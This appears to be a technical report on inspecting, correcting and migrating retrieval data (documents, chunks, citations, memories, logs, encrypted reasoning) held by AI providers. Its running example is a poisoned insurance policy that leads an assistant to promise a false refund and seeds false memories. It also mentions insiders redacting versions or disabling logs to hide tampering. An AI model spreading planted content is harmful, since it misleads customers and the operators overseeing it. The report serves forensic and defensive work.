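# Inspecting, correcting and moving retrieval data held by AI model providers

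## How a hosted retrieval system produces an answer, and who holds each part

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a chosen collection of documents. Software searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input from which the model writes its answer. Companies use RAG because a model's training does not cover their contracts and price lists, and because replacing a document is much cheaper than retraining a model.

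The operator is the company or person who builds and runs such an application (European law often says "deployer" or "customer"). The provider is the company that hosts the model, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon Web Services (AWS). An operator can keep its documents, run the search itself and send the provider only the finished input. Or it can hand the documents over to the provider to store, split, index and search, which makes the collection a hosted store. AWS announced a fully managed product of this kind in June (*Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available*, 2026) and recommends it for most purposes over the older version, in which customers run their own database (*Build a managed knowledge base*).

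A provider that runs the whole system holds the files, the passages cut from them, the search index, the assistant's memories and the records of past conversations. These are all provider-held retrieval state, meaning data on the provider's servers that shapes later answers. When any of this data is wrong, the operator can see and repair only what the provider's interface exposes.

### From upload to citation

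Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. The collection has 10,000 policy documents of 8,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one, so each document is very roughly 6,000 English words). Someone has falsified one document to promise a refund the insurer never offered. This is a poisoned document, a stored text that someone planted or altered to make the model give the answer they want. A customer who holds that policy asks, "Can I get my money back if I cancel in the second month?"

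*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from document to answer into six stages: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, assembly of the input, generation, and the response with any later repair. Following the insurer's question requires slightly finer steps.

**Upload and text extraction.** The insurer sends its files, and the provider's software extracts the text from them. The provider then holds two versions of each policy, the file and the extracted text, which can differ. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a tool that OpenAI shut down on August 26, 2026, lists images inside documents among the things the tool could not parse, so a refund table pasted in as a picture would never have reached the index. The insurer can read the extracted text if the interface returns it, as OpenAI's *Retrieve vector store file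 content* does for files in a hosted store. Google deletes the raw file after 48 hours, after which the insurer's own copy may be the only complete one. Google keeps the data it made from the file until the operator deletes that data or Google retires the embedding model.

**Chunking.** The software then cuts the text into chunks, the passages that the system indexes and retrieves. The defaults in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide are 800 tokens per chunk, with an overlap of 400 between neighbors, so a new chunk begins every 400 tokens. In an 8,000-token policy the first chunk begins at token 0 and the last at token 7,200, which gives

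(8,000 − 800) ÷ 400 + 1 = 19 chunks per document,

or 190,000 for the collection. The overlap nearly doubles the stored text, since 19 chunks of 800 tokens come to 15,200. Only the first and last 400 tokens of a policy appear once. The 7,200 tokens between them, 90 percent of the document, appear twice.

A sentence that crosses a 400-token mark is complete in only one chunk and cut off in the neighboring chunks, which happens to about 7 percent of 30-token sentences. Roughly five sentences in six are complete in two chunks. The false refund rule is most likely one of these, so anyone correcting the store chunk by chunk would have to find both copies among 190,000 chunks.

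**Embedding and indexing.** An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software compares meanings by comparing these lists. In OpenAI's illustration, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in 1969 shares no words with the question but has a similarity of 65 percent, compared with 28 percent for a sentence about eating a moon cake, which has the greatest word overlap.

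The length of the list depends on the model. OpenAI's old Assistants tool used 256 numbers by default, and the models in AWS's *Prerequisites for using a vector store you created for a knowledge base* use up to 1,536. An embedding can be compared only with others from the same model, even when the lists are the same length. LLM Gateway's *Gemini Embedding 2*, a reseller's product page, lists Google's newer embedding model as incompatible with its predecessor. The provider stores the embeddings and the chunk text together in an index, which the operator accesses by searching. Reading the embeddings would help the insurer very little, because a person can check the text for a false refund rule but can't spot one in a list of 256 numbers.

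**Query rewriting and search.** OpenAI's current tool runs a search only if the model calls for one, so an answer may not draw on any document. If a search does run, it may use a rewritten version of the customer's question. In OpenAI's example, a full sentence about wanting to know the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". The Assistants tool also broke complex questions into several parallel searches and combined keyword matching with embeddings. The insurer therefore needs both the original question and the rewritten query to reconstruct why a passage came up.

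**Ranking.** The system scores the candidates and passes on the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k. The Assistants tool passed at most 20 chunks to its main models, within a budget of 16,000 tokens, which is 20 chunks of 800 tokens each. The model would receive at most 1/5,000 of the insurer's 80 million tokens.

Whether the false rule is in that part depends a good deal on how the insurer set up the search. If every policy has a refund clause in two chunks, the search has some 20,000 such chunks to choose from and returns only 20, so it may well leave out the false one unless the attacker has written it to rank high. But a sensible insurer would label each file with its policy number and limit the search to the customer's own policy, which OpenAI's current search allows. That leaves only 19 chunks, all within the limit of 20, so the false rule reaches the model every time this customer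 asks.

The ranking can also change even if the insurer does nothing. According to the Assistants manual, the "auto" setting uses the newest ranker available, so the same question could return different chunks a month later. Operators could choose a dated version instead.

**Input, answer and citation.** The provider's software places the chosen chunks in the model's input, and the model writes the answer. The answer's grounding is the material in the input that it actually depends on. That may be one of the 20 chunks, several, or none if the model answered from its training. The provider has the full input at this point. The operator gets the answer and its citations, and OpenAI's *File search* returns the retrieved passages only if the operator asks for them. In OpenAI's sample response, a citation gives a file and a position in the answer, so the insurer can identify the source document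 but not which of its 19 chunks was used. Google's citations may also include a page number.

OpenAI then keeps the response for 30 days by default, and keeps files, hosted stores and stored conversations until the operator deletes them. An insurer that kept no log of its own and learns of the false refund in the sixth week may therefore find that the record of the answer has been deleted, even though the documents are still stored.

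### Three arrangements

In the arrangement described so far, the provider holds every part of the system. Two other common arrangements move different parts to the operator.

| | Provider hosts everything | Provider searches storage the operator owns | Operator runs retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | Provider has a copy, in some services only briefly | Operator | Operator |
| Chunks and embeddings | Provider | Operator's database, which the provider's software fills | Operator |
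| Query rewriting and ranking | Provider | Mostly provider | Operator |
| Assembly of the model's input | Provider | Provider | Operator |
| Running the model | Provider | Provider | Provider |

In the middle arrangement, the operator owns the database and the provider's software works on it. The AWS instructions for a PostgreSQL database call for a table with one column for embeddings, one for the chunk text and one for metadata, including what the system needs to attribute a chunk to its source. The insurer can therefore search the text column for the words of the false refund rule and get back every chunk that contains them, without any ranking. Microsoft's similar "standard setup" stores files, chunks and embeddings, search indexes and conversation history in the customer's own Azure accounts.

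An operator that owns the storage still does not run the search. The insurer can read all 190,000 chunks, but it cannot tell which 20 were added to the model's input last Tuesday unless the provider's software recorded them.

Convenience also favors letting the provider host the data. According to Microsoft's *Use your own resources*, the service manages the storage unless the customer arranges otherwise. Microsoft's web portal supports only the basic, Microsoft-hosted version, and the standard version requires either 30 to 45 minutes of manual setup or a deployment template. To switch a project later, an operator has to delete it and build it again. AWS offers agentic retrieval, in which a model plans and runs several searches before answering, only in the version it hosts itself. An operator that accepted the defaults at the start may discover what it gave up only after an incident, when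 switching is most awkward.

When the operator runs retrieval itself, the provider receives an input that already contains the retrieved passages. In the format that Anthropic's *Search results* describes, the operator sends each passage with a title and a source label it chooses, such as an internal article number. Citations include that label and the full text of the cited block. They are off by default here too, but even without them the operator can log the entire input before sending it and read the log without anyone's permission.

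Even this arrangement leaves the insurer partly dependent on the provider. Google's *Embeddings* presents its embedding models as a component for operators who build their own retrieval. OpenAI's embedding service stores no application data after the call, although abuse-monitoring logs may last up to 30 days. The insurer can therefore buy embeddings without leaving an index with the provider. But every new question needs an embedding from the same model as the chunks, so if the provider withdraws that model, the insurer has to recompute all 190,000 chunk embeddings.

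### Documents and memories

The insurer in the example wrote its policies, so it presumably has copies elsewhere and can upload clean ones. Memories are different because the system writes them itself.

AWS's *Memory types* describes how one such service works. The service first stores the raw conversation as a series of events. In the background, a second process extracts what look like lasting facts, summaries and preferences, and consolidates them with what it extracted earlier. If a shopper mentions a favorite shoe brand, the assistant can suggest that brand in another conversation weeks later. The service retrieves memories much as it would documents, by searching for those closest in meaning to the question.

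Suppose the assistant has told the customer about the false refund, and the memory process records that this customer may cancel in the second month. That record is derived state, meaning a memory, summary or conversation record that the system produced from a document and that can outlast it. The insurer can't remove the memory by deleting the poisoned policy or the conversation. AWS's *Use short-term memory* warns that deleting an event leaves the information derived from it in long-term memory, where the operator must delete it separately.

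The original conversation may also be deleted before the memory made from it. According to AWS's *Memory*, raw events expire after a period the operator sets, from 1 to 365 days. After that, the insurer can't check the stored sentence about a refund against the conversation unless it kept its own logs. Consolidation makes checking harder still, because one memory may combine several conversations.

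### Inspecting, correcting and moving

After the complaint comes in, the insurer needs to find out whether it can inspect what the answer was based on, correct any errors, and move its data to another provider if it no longer trusts this one.

Some obstacles to any of these come from the provider's interface, which may not offer something at all or may leave it off by default, as OpenAI's does with retrieved passages. Others would remain even if the insurer kept every file on its own disks. For example, a complete log of the 20 chunks in the input does not show which of them the answer depended on.

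An insurer that can inspect its retrieval data may still fail to correct it. It may see the false rule in the retrieved passages and delete the document, but keep giving the wrong answer because a stored memory still contains the rule. In its own database, it may delete the chunk it saw and miss the overlapping one. An insurer can also correct the data without finding the error. If it has clean originals, it can remove the poisoned text by emptying the store and uploading all 10,000 policies again, without learning which document was false or how many customers it misled.

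Being able to move data is separate from being able to inspect or correct it. If the insurer has its original documents, it can load them into a competitor's store. But if it never found the false policy, it will move that too, and the records that might have helped it find the policy will stay with the old provider. Even an insurer that can read and delete every item in its current store may be unable to move much of it in usable form. The embeddings are useless without the model that made them, and a memory built from a year of conversations has no source file to upload elsewhere.

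## What provider documentation shows about inspecting hosted document stores

After the complaint, the insurer has to find out which text the model received before it gave the wrong refund terms. How much it can learn depends on what the provider lets customers read back. The table compares four arrangements: OpenAI's hosted store, Google's equivalent (File Search), AWS or Microsoft services that search a database the operator owns, and Anthropic's search-result format, in which the operator runs the search and the model adds citations. "None documented" means the provider's guide describes no way to get the item, though one may exist.

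| | OpenAI hosted store | Google File Search | AWS or Microsoft with the operator's own storage | Anthropic search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Developers report that downloads fail | Google deletes it after 48 hours | Operator has it | Operator has it |
| Extracted text | Yes, one file at a time | None documented | In the operator's database, as chunks | Operator has it |
| Chunk boundaries | Visible only through search results | None documented for text | In the operator's database | Operator sets them |
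| Embeddings | None documented | None documented | In the operator's database | Operator has them, if it uses any |
| Rewritten query | Yes, by default | None documented | Depends on the provider's software | Operator can log it |
| Retrieved chunks with scores | Yes, on request | Citations only | Operator can search the database itself | Operator can log them |
| Ranker version | Operator can fix it, but results don't name it | None documented | Depends on the provider's software | Operator chooses it |
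| Citation detail | File and position in the answer | File, sometimes page, and the operator's own labels | AWS stores source details beside each chunk | Operator's label and the full cited text |
| Access log | Administrative events only | None documented | Operator's database can log searches | Operator can keep one |

### Recovering the documents

An operator that uses OpenAI's hosted store probably can't download the files it uploaded. OpenAI's file interface reference, *Files*, lists a call that retrieves a file's content and mentions no restriction on it. But a developer who tried the call, in the forum thread *File uploads error*, got the message "Not allowed to download files of purpose: user_data". The purpose is a label the customer chooses for each upload. The developer got a similar error for the purpose "assistants", which the sample code in OpenAI's file search guide uses, so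 an insurer that copied the sample should expect the same refusal.

Developers in the thread disagreed about the cause. One called the error a bug because downloads had worked the week before. Another thought the change was deliberate, and a third pointed out that without it, anyone with the company's API key (the password its software uses) could read end users' files. The same error appears in an older thread, *Not allowed to download files of purpose*, and because the message names the file's purpose, it looks much more like a rule than a malfunction. OpenAI's reference doesn't settle the matter, so an operator should try downloading one file before relying on the provider as a backup. The developer who started *Unable to retrieve Assistant file content* was already storing a second copy of every upload with Amazon.

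The extracted text is easier to get than the file, and more useful to this insurer because the chunks are made from that text. OpenAI returns it file by file, so the insurer could download the text of all 10,000 policies and compare it with the text of its clean originals. But if the insurer extracts the clean text with its own software, harmless differences in spacing and table layout will probably make the real ones hard to find. It would do better to upload the clean originals to a second hosted store and compare the text OpenAI extracts in each store.

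That second store would cost less than 20 cents a day. The chunks contain 152 million tokens, or about 0.6 GB of text at four bytes per token, and the embeddings add between 0.2 and 1.2 GB depending on their length. OpenAI charges $0.10 per GB per day after the first gigabyte.

The file records allow an even quicker check, because OpenAI records each file's size in bytes and creation time. Its interface can upload, list, retrieve and delete files but not edit them, so if someone swapped a policy after the insurer first loaded the collection, the false version must be a new file with a later date. Comparing sizes can also catch a file altered before the first upload, unless the attacker kept the length the same.

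Google's guide describes much less support for inspecting documents. It covers calls that list the documents in a store, fetch information about one document, and delete one, but no call that returns a document's text. Once Google has deleted the raw file, an insurer that suspects the stored copy of a policy is wrong can ask a model questions about the policy, or delete the stored copy and upload a clean one.

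### Chunks and search results

Neither company documents a way to list every chunk. OpenAI's closest substitute is the direct search described in *Search vector store*, which doesn't involve the model that writes the answer. Each result includes the chunk's text, its similarity score, the file's name and ID, and any labels the operator attached to the file, but not the chunk's number or position within the file. A search returns 10 results by default and at most 50. The response includes a token for fetching the next page, but no documented search setting accepts it, so the insurer has no documented way to page through its 190,000 chunks.

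It can still go through a single policy. If the insurer limits the search to one file, the 19 chunks fit within the 50 results, and almost any query should bring back all of them. With OpenAI's default chunking this works for documents of up to

800 + 49 × 400 = 20,400 tokens.

A longer contract would need several searches with different wording. The insurer could then compare the chunks it found with the extracted text to see whether any part was missing.

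OpenAI returns no embeddings through either the text call or the search, though an investigator would have little use for them.

Google's guide presents search only as a tool that a model calls, so the operator can't run a query directly and look at the results. Images are the only chunks the operator can access. When the model refers to one, Google's citation includes a permanent ID that the operator can use to download the exact chunk. An insurer that had uploaded a refund table as a picture could recover the image the model received, but the guide describes nothing similar for typed text.

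The insurer also needs the rewritten queries, which it can't work out afterwards from the customer's words. In the forum thread *Responses API file_search intermittently returns zero results for the same prompt*, a developer posted two runs of the same request to summarize a person's work experience. Both runs used the original sentence and four variations as search queries, but the variations differed. One run's queries included the phrase "CV or resume in uploaded documents", and the other's included "Work history of the person described in the documents." OpenAI includes these queries in the model's response by default. In a direct search, OpenAI rewrites the query only if the operator turns rewriting on, and then returns the rewritten query with the results.

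If the "include" option is on, OpenAI's response also contains the text, score and file of each retrieved chunk. Otherwise, the only signs of a search are the list of queries and any citations, neither of which contains the false refund rule.

The scores are hard to interpret without knowing which ranker produced them, and the results have no field for the version the service used. If an insurer left the ranker setting on "auto" and repeats the search six weeks later, it can't tell whether a different order comes from a new ranker or from a change in the documents. Operators can also set a minimum score, which hides weaker matches, and adjust how much weight the search gives to meaning and to shared keywords. To repeat a search, the insurer would have to log all these settings.

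### How far a citation narrows the search

Developers who moved from OpenAI's older Assistants tool found that citations giving only a file and a position in the answer were not enough. The team that started the thread *File Search Annotations reference a file rather than a chunk* wanted to show its users the passage behind an answer but could show only the file. Two other participants said the older tool had let them link a citation to a chunk.

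The older tool may not have been as dependable as they remembered. In another thread, *How can I correlate inline citations with file search results?*, a developer still using it through Microsoft's cloud had the same problem. The developer could get the retrieved chunks, but some were irrelevant, and nothing connected the citations to the right ones. The limitation persists, as OpenAI's *Get a model response*, the reference for fetching a stored answer, describes file citations with only the file's ID, its name and the position.

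Citing a file identifies the chunk only if the search returned no other chunks from that file. The insurer limits each search to the customer's own policy, so all 19 chunks come from one file and the citation adds no information. The insurer could instead upload each section of a policy as a separate file with the same policy number attached. A citation would then lead to the cancellation section, for example, but the insurer would have many more files to keep in order.

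Google's citations can narrow the search further because they may include a page number for documents such as PDFs. In a 6,000-word policy, that would leave one page of about 500 words to check. The citations also return any labels the operator attached at upload. If the insurer labeled every policy with a version number and the employee who approved it, a citation of the false policy might show at once that the approval was missing. Google's examples also contain a field called "source", but the guide doesn't explain whether it holds the passage, a link or something else.

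Anthropic's citations are the most detailed, and this detail is easier to provide because the operator has already supplied the passages. Each citation gives the operator's label, the cited text and the position of the search result in the input. A block is the smallest unit that the model can cite. If the insurer sends each 800-token chunk as one block, every citation returns the whole chunk. If it sends each sentence as a separate block, a citation can point to the sentence that promises the refund. The insurer can also put its own chunk number in the label, so that the citation identifies a row in its database.

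Operators can easily lose these citations by accident. They are off by default, and the operator has to use the same setting for every search result in a request. Anthropic also warns that the model may produce few or no citations when told to return only JSON, a structured format that software can read. Many applications request only JSON because they pass the model's answer to other programs.

None of these formats guarantees that the answer really depended on the cited text, which is a question for experiments.

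### Who read or changed the store

OpenAI's audit log doesn't show who added the false policy or which customers' questions retrieved it, as an access log might. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists 59 types of event, including logins, new API keys, and changes to users' roles and to projects. None records an upload to a hosted store, a search, or the reading of a file. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, the log is separate from the content of requests and responses, and an owner of the customer's account has to turn it on.

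The log could still help indirectly. If an attacker created a new API key the day before the false policy arrived, the log would show the key, the permissions requested for it and the account that created it. If an insider used an existing key, the log would contain nothing about the upload. The insurer would then have only the file's creation time and whatever its own systems recorded.

A separate setting controls whether OpenAI logs data from no API calls, individual calls, selected projects or all projects. If the insurer has turned on the audit log, it records changes to this setting, so switching off call logging to hide an attack would itself be recorded.

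Stored responses can be hard to find. In the thread *Some customer are asking me to erase all data from openai*, a forum member explained that software can't retrieve a list of stored responses from OpenAI. The operator has to know the ID of the response it wants, although OpenAI's website does display a log. An insurer should therefore save the response ID with each customer conversation. Otherwise, an employee would have to look through the log on OpenAI's website for the answer that misled a customer.

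### When the operator owns the storage

AWS and Microsoft remove several of these obstacles for operators that supply their own storage. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, a model's tools include file search and Azure AI Search, Microsoft's general search service. Under the standard setup, the customer owns the search index and can inspect it without going through the model.

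A PostgreSQL table of the kind AWS specifies for Bedrock Knowledge Bases is even easier to examine. The insurer can search the text for the false rule, and it can also compare the table with a backup from before the incident to list every chunk added or changed since, without having to guess how the rule was worded. Neither OpenAI nor Google documents a similar comparison for a hosted store.

Owning the database may also help the insurer reconstruct a particular answer. PostgreSQL can log each query it receives, but doesn't by default. If the insurer had turned this logging on, the log could contain the search that the provider's software ran last Tuesday, including the embedding of the customer's question. The insurer could run the search again on a backup from that day and get nearly the same chunks. It still couldn't be sure what the model received, because the provider's software may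 rerank the chunks or discard some after the database returns them.

Anthropic's format removes this uncertainty because the insurer's own software puts the passages into the request. The insurer has to build and maintain the search, which a hosted store would otherwise handle, but it can answer most of the questions in this section by reading its own log.

### What the insurer must switch on in advance

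Suppose the insurer uses OpenAI's hosted store, the customer asked about the refund in the first week, and the complaint arrives in the sixth. Three methods might recover the chunk, and each depends on something the insurer did before the wrong answer was given.

The most reliable method is to request the search results with every answer and save the complete response in the insurer's own log. The log then contains the queries, the 19 chunks and their scores, and an employee can search it for the refund rule even if OpenAI has since deleted the response or someone has removed the false policy. The log would need little storage, since 19 chunks come to about 60 kB of text, or about 22 GB a year at 1,000 questions a day.

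If the insurer never requested the search results, it could try to fetch them from the stored response, because OpenAI accepts the same "include" option when a customer retrieves one. OpenAI's reference doesn't make clear whether this works when the original request left the results out, so the insurer should test it before an incident. The insurer also needs the response ID, and the response must still exist. By the sixth week it probably won't, because OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default.

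Some customers have OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores no responses, even if a request has storage turned on. The arrangement doesn't cover hosted document stores. If an insurer chose it to protect its customers, OpenAI would still hold all 10,000 policies, including the false one, but would have no record of the answers that used them.

The last method is to repeat the search. The insurer needs the queries from the original answer, so it must have saved at least the ordinary response. It should run them with rewriting turned off and with the original filter, dated ranker version and number of results. Because the filter limits the search to one policy with 19 chunks, the results should include the false rule however the ranker orders them. Without the filter, a small change in ranking could exclude the rule.

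Repeating the search works only while the false policy is still in the store. An insurer that deletes the document as soon as it suspects a problem may stop the harm but destroy the evidence. Before deleting the document, the insurer should take a few minutes to save the extracted text, the file record and the results of a search.

With Google, the insurer needs to save the citations as they arrive, attach useful labels at upload, and keep the original files itself. With Anthropic, it needs to log the request and turn on citations. The log alone would contain every passage the model received, and the citations would suggest which to read first.

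### Where services depart from their documentation

Documentation describes what a service should return but can't show whether it does, and developers have reported failures that would mislead an investigator.

In the thread about intermittent empty results, the developer found that the same question sometimes got a good answer and sometimes retrieved no documents. To rule out the model as the cause, the developer ran 50 direct searches on an unchanged store, using three fixed queries and pausing two seconds between searches. Twelve of the 50 returned nothing, with no error message. All twelve came back in under 1.1 seconds, while successful searches usually took three to seven seconds, which suggests that the failed searches never reached the index.

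The 24 percent failure rate comes from one developer testing one store, so it is weak evidence about the service in general. Another developer, in the thread *Bug*, reported about one failure in 50. But the longer test is good evidence that the problem existed, since the developer who ran it published the script and the ID of every failed request. If a search failed this way, the insurer would see the same empty result as if the false rule were gone. If 24 percent of searches failed independently, three in a row would come back empty by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. If failures come in bursts, as they might during an outage, repeating a search within a few seconds would give much weaker evidence that the rule was gone.

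The main report in the *Bug* thread concerns new stores. A developer uploaded a document of more than 1,200 pages, waited until OpenAI reported the store's status as "completed", and immediately began asking questions. The first searches found nothing. The developer could tell because the model's input was only about 10,000 tokens, compared with nearly 78,000 for the same question when an older store was also available. In one run, the input grew from about 10,000 to 110,000 tokens over five questions as the index became ready. Until then, users received answers wrongly stating that material was missing from the record.

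The insurer could easily run into this problem after an incident. If it empties the store, uploads clean policies and reopens the assistant as soon as the status changes, the assistant may tell customers that their policies have no refund clause. The developer worked around the problem by waiting and running test queries until they returned something. One reply in the thread promised an investigation, but nobody has announced a fix there, and the thread was last active in May 2026.

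A further fault affects OpenAI's Evals API, which lets customers run a set of test questions and grade the answers. An insurer might use it to see which of several hundred refund questions bring up the false rule. In the thread *Evals API*, a developer tested two models and found that the field for search results was empty for every question, even when the answers contained citations. The developer tried the "include" option in three places, and the service rejected it each time. The only remaining clue was again the size of the input, which was about 10,000 tokens with retrieved text and 3,000 without. No reply from OpenAI appears in the thread, so it is unclear whether the fault persists. The insurer could avoid the problem by sending its test questions through the ordinary interface, where the option works.

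Google's customers have described similar trouble. In *What actually works?*, a developer on a paid plan reported that File Search gave reliable answers one day and retrieved nothing the next, with the same store and settings. The report has no counts or request IDs, so it is weaker evidence than the 50-search test.

Providers' incident notices may not cover all such problems. OpenAI's *File Search not working across Responses and Assistance API* (2025) records an outage on September 10, 2025, that was fully resolved a little over three hours after the first notice. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread titled "File Search Still Broken - Day 4 of Production Outage" was still active on September 22. Either the repair didn't reach every customer or a new problem followed it.

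An operator can check for these failures with a harmless test document that contains an invented fact, such as a refund code that exists nowhere else. The operator then asks about the code every hour with search results switched on. Because the operator knows the document is in the store, an empty result can only mean that the search failed. The record of these tests would also show whether the search was working in the hour when a particular customer asked about a refund.

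## What provider documentation shows about inspecting memory and encrypted state

Even after the insurer deletes the false policy, the refund rule can remain in the assistant's memories or in a conversation that a customer still has open. Some of these records are plain text that the insurer can read and edit. Others are encrypted state, which the insurer can store and send back to the provider but can't read.

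### Memories stored as files

Anthropic's memory stores are the easiest to inspect. They are part of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps). *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder in its sandbox, the isolated computer where it works. The agent reads and writes memories like any other file, and the insurer can open and edit them through Anthropic's website or API.

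Suppose the agent looks up a customer's policy, finds the false rule, and writes in a memory file that this customer may cancel in the second month. An employee who opens the file will see the sentence but also needs to know how it got there. Every change to a memory creates a version, which nobody can alter afterwards except by redacting it. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, and who or what made it: a person, an API key, a service account (a login for software) or an agent's session.

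If the agent wrote the memory, the version records the session but not the person who started it, so the insurer should keep its own record of which customer each session served. The insurer can also read the session's log, where the agent's file reads and writes appear as ordinary tool calls. The log will probably contain the policy passage that the agent read just before writing the memory. Logs of later sessions show which memory files the agent opened, so the insurer can find other answers that may have depended on the false memory.

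Each memory also has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does. Anthropic's *Memories* explains how to compute it, so the insurer can compute the same hashes from its own backup. A store holds up to 10,000 memories, and a listing that includes their text returns at most 20 at a time, so reading a full store takes 500 requests. If the insurer compares hashes first, it needs to fetch the text of only the memories that have changed since the backup. This check would not detect a false memory that was already in the backup.

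Redaction is for removing personal data or leaked passwords from old versions. It blanks the text, file path, size and hash but leaves the record of who made the change and when. An insider could use it to destroy evidence, although the redacted version would stay in the version list with the time of its redaction. The operator can't redact the current version of a live memory without first overwriting or deleting the memory.

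Anthropic has no restore command, so to undo a change the insurer must read the earlier version and write its text back, which works only while Anthropic keeps that version. Merging memories is less of a problem for an investigator here than in AWS's service, because Anthropic's "dreaming" sessions put the merged memories in a new store and leave the original unchanged.

### Memories that a service extracts from conversations

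Microsoft's memory service, still in preview, provides less information for tracing memories. According to *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)*, the service automatically extracts memories from each conversation, by default after five minutes of inactivity. The operator can list, read, create, edit and delete individual memories. In the guide's examples, a listed memory has an ID, a kind (such as "user profile") and its text.

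The guide describes no version history and no field that identifies the conversation a memory came from. If an employee corrects the false refund memory, the insurer should assume the old wording is lost unless it saved a copy. Microsoft advises operators to record all deletions in a tamper-evident audit trail, which they would have to build themselves.

Operators can recover some of the missing history by saving what the service returns. When an operator submits a conversation directly to the memory store, the service returns a list of the changes, with each memory's ID and text. The insurer could save that list with the conversation. When the service updates memories in the background after an agent's answer, the guide describes a similar list only if the customer explicitly asked the agent to remember or forget something.

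Searching all the memories for the false rule also takes some preparation, because Microsoft divides a store into scopes, typically one per customer, and a direct call has to specify the scope. An insurer with 10,000 customers would need a complete list of its scopes and at least 10,000 calls. It could export the memories the same way, since the guide describes no separate export command.

Operators can set memories to expire, but Microsoft resets a memory's last-updated time whenever it merges new information into it. If the expiry period runs from that time, a false memory about a customer who writes every week could outlast a 30-day limit.

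Tracing a memory to its source is easier in AWS's service, which also keeps the raw conversation for a limited time.

### What OpenAI lets operators list

OpenAI offers two ways to keep a conversation on its servers. The Conversations API stores the messages and tool calls while the operator's software runs the application. The Agents API, which OpenAI released on September 10, 2026, also runs the harness. The harness is the software that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and decides what stays in its input. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes this harness as the same one that powers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

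| | Conversations API | Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| List of conversations or sessions | None, according to a developer | Yes |
| Messages to and from the user | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieved document passages | On request | In the results of the operator's own search tool |
| Web searches | Sources and results on request | The search action, without the results |
| Output of code or commands | On request | Yes, with no sign of whether it is complete |
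| Reasoning | Summary, with an encrypted version on request | Summary |
| Compaction | Encrypted item | Not among the documented output types |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | Plain text or encrypted |

The Conversations API may let the insurer recover the false passage in the sixth week, because OpenAI's 30-day limit does not apply to conversations or to the items of responses attached to them. OpenAI's *List items* shows that an operator can request retrieved passages when it lists a conversation's items. As with stored responses, the insurer should test whether this works if the original request did not ask for the passages.

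The insurer can delete a false promise from the conversation but can't edit it, since OpenAI's *Items* documents calls to create, list, retrieve and delete items but none to edit them. The insurer also needs the conversation's ID. In *New*, a forum thread about the feature's release, a developer complained that there was no way to list conversations.

A listing may also be incomplete. In the thread *OpenAIConversationsSession loses prior assistant items on gpt-5.4 / gpt-5.5*, a developer found that the assistant's message was in the list right after an answer but missing later in the conversation. The software hadn't deleted anything, and whether the fault appeared depended only on the model, so the cause was probably on OpenAI's servers. This is one developer's report about older models, but if the fault recurred, the insurer could lose its only record of what the assistant had promised.

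#### Reading an Agents API session

OpenAI's session guide shows how to list the sessions in a project, so the insurer doesn't have to know every ID in advance. Document searches may be easier to inspect here than in OpenAI's hosted store. OpenAI's *Agents* doesn't include hosted document search in its list of tools, so the insurer would have to supply its own. It could do this with a function in its application or a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The retrieved passages would then pass through the insurer's software, which could log them, and OpenAI would save them with the session.

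Other steps are harder to follow. An agent can delegate work to subagents, and the messages between them may be encrypted. If the main agent passed the false rule to a subagent this way, the insurer could see the search that found the rule and the final answer, but not the instruction in between. Saved command output may also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* warns that the API doesn't indicate whether the service cut the output short, so a saved output without the refund rule doesn't prove that the rule was missing from the full output.

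Traces give the most detailed view. OpenAI's *Tracing* explains that a trace shows the recorded input and output of each model response, the tool calls and the work of subagents. OpenAI records traces by default, but an operator can download them only if the export feature is on for the operator's organization. The guide's example trace covers 97 seconds, in which three agents produced 11 model responses, made 10 tool calls and used 252,468 tokens.

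The guide doesn't guarantee that a trace contains everything the model read. In the example, the main agent's six responses used 126,390 input tokens, or about 21,000 each. An auditor could count the tokens in the recorded inputs and compare the total with 126,390. A large gap would mean that the model also read material missing from the trace, which could be harmless tool definitions or a summary of earlier work.

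An operator that wants a fuller record should save events as they happen, because the saved items don't include every intermediate event, according to OpenAI's guide to events. OpenAI also keeps the session until someone deletes it. OpenAI's *Agents API* says zero data retention isn't available, even to operators that run the sandbox on their own computers.

### Encrypted reasoning and compaction

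A reasoning model generates reasoning before it answers, and it does better on long tasks if it receives that reasoning again in later steps. When OpenAI stores the conversation, the operator only has to refer to the previous response. When the operator stores it, OpenAI returns the reasoning encrypted, and the operator sends it back with the next request. Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning, according to Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. Some providers offer a readable summary, but the summary is not the text that the model receives in the next step.

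Anthropic also signs the reasoning blocks of its model, Claude. A cryptographer discovered this from an error message while connecting an agent to Claude. The resulting post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), infers that tampering with the blocks must have security implications. A signature lets the provider detect any change, so an operator couldn't correct a false statement in the reasoning even if they could read it.

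Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter stored form so the model can continue. In OpenAI's version, the operator sets a limit, such as 200,000 tokens. When the conversation exceeds it, the server produces an encrypted item and removes older material from the model's input. OpenAI's guide describes the item as "not intended to be human-interpretable".

Compaction may leave much less of the conversation readable. In February 2026, OpenAI's reference described the compacted output as all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, that item replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls and tool results. The customer's question about the refund would remain readable, but the false policy passage and the assistant's promise would not. OpenAI's current guide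 is less specific and allows for other items to remain.

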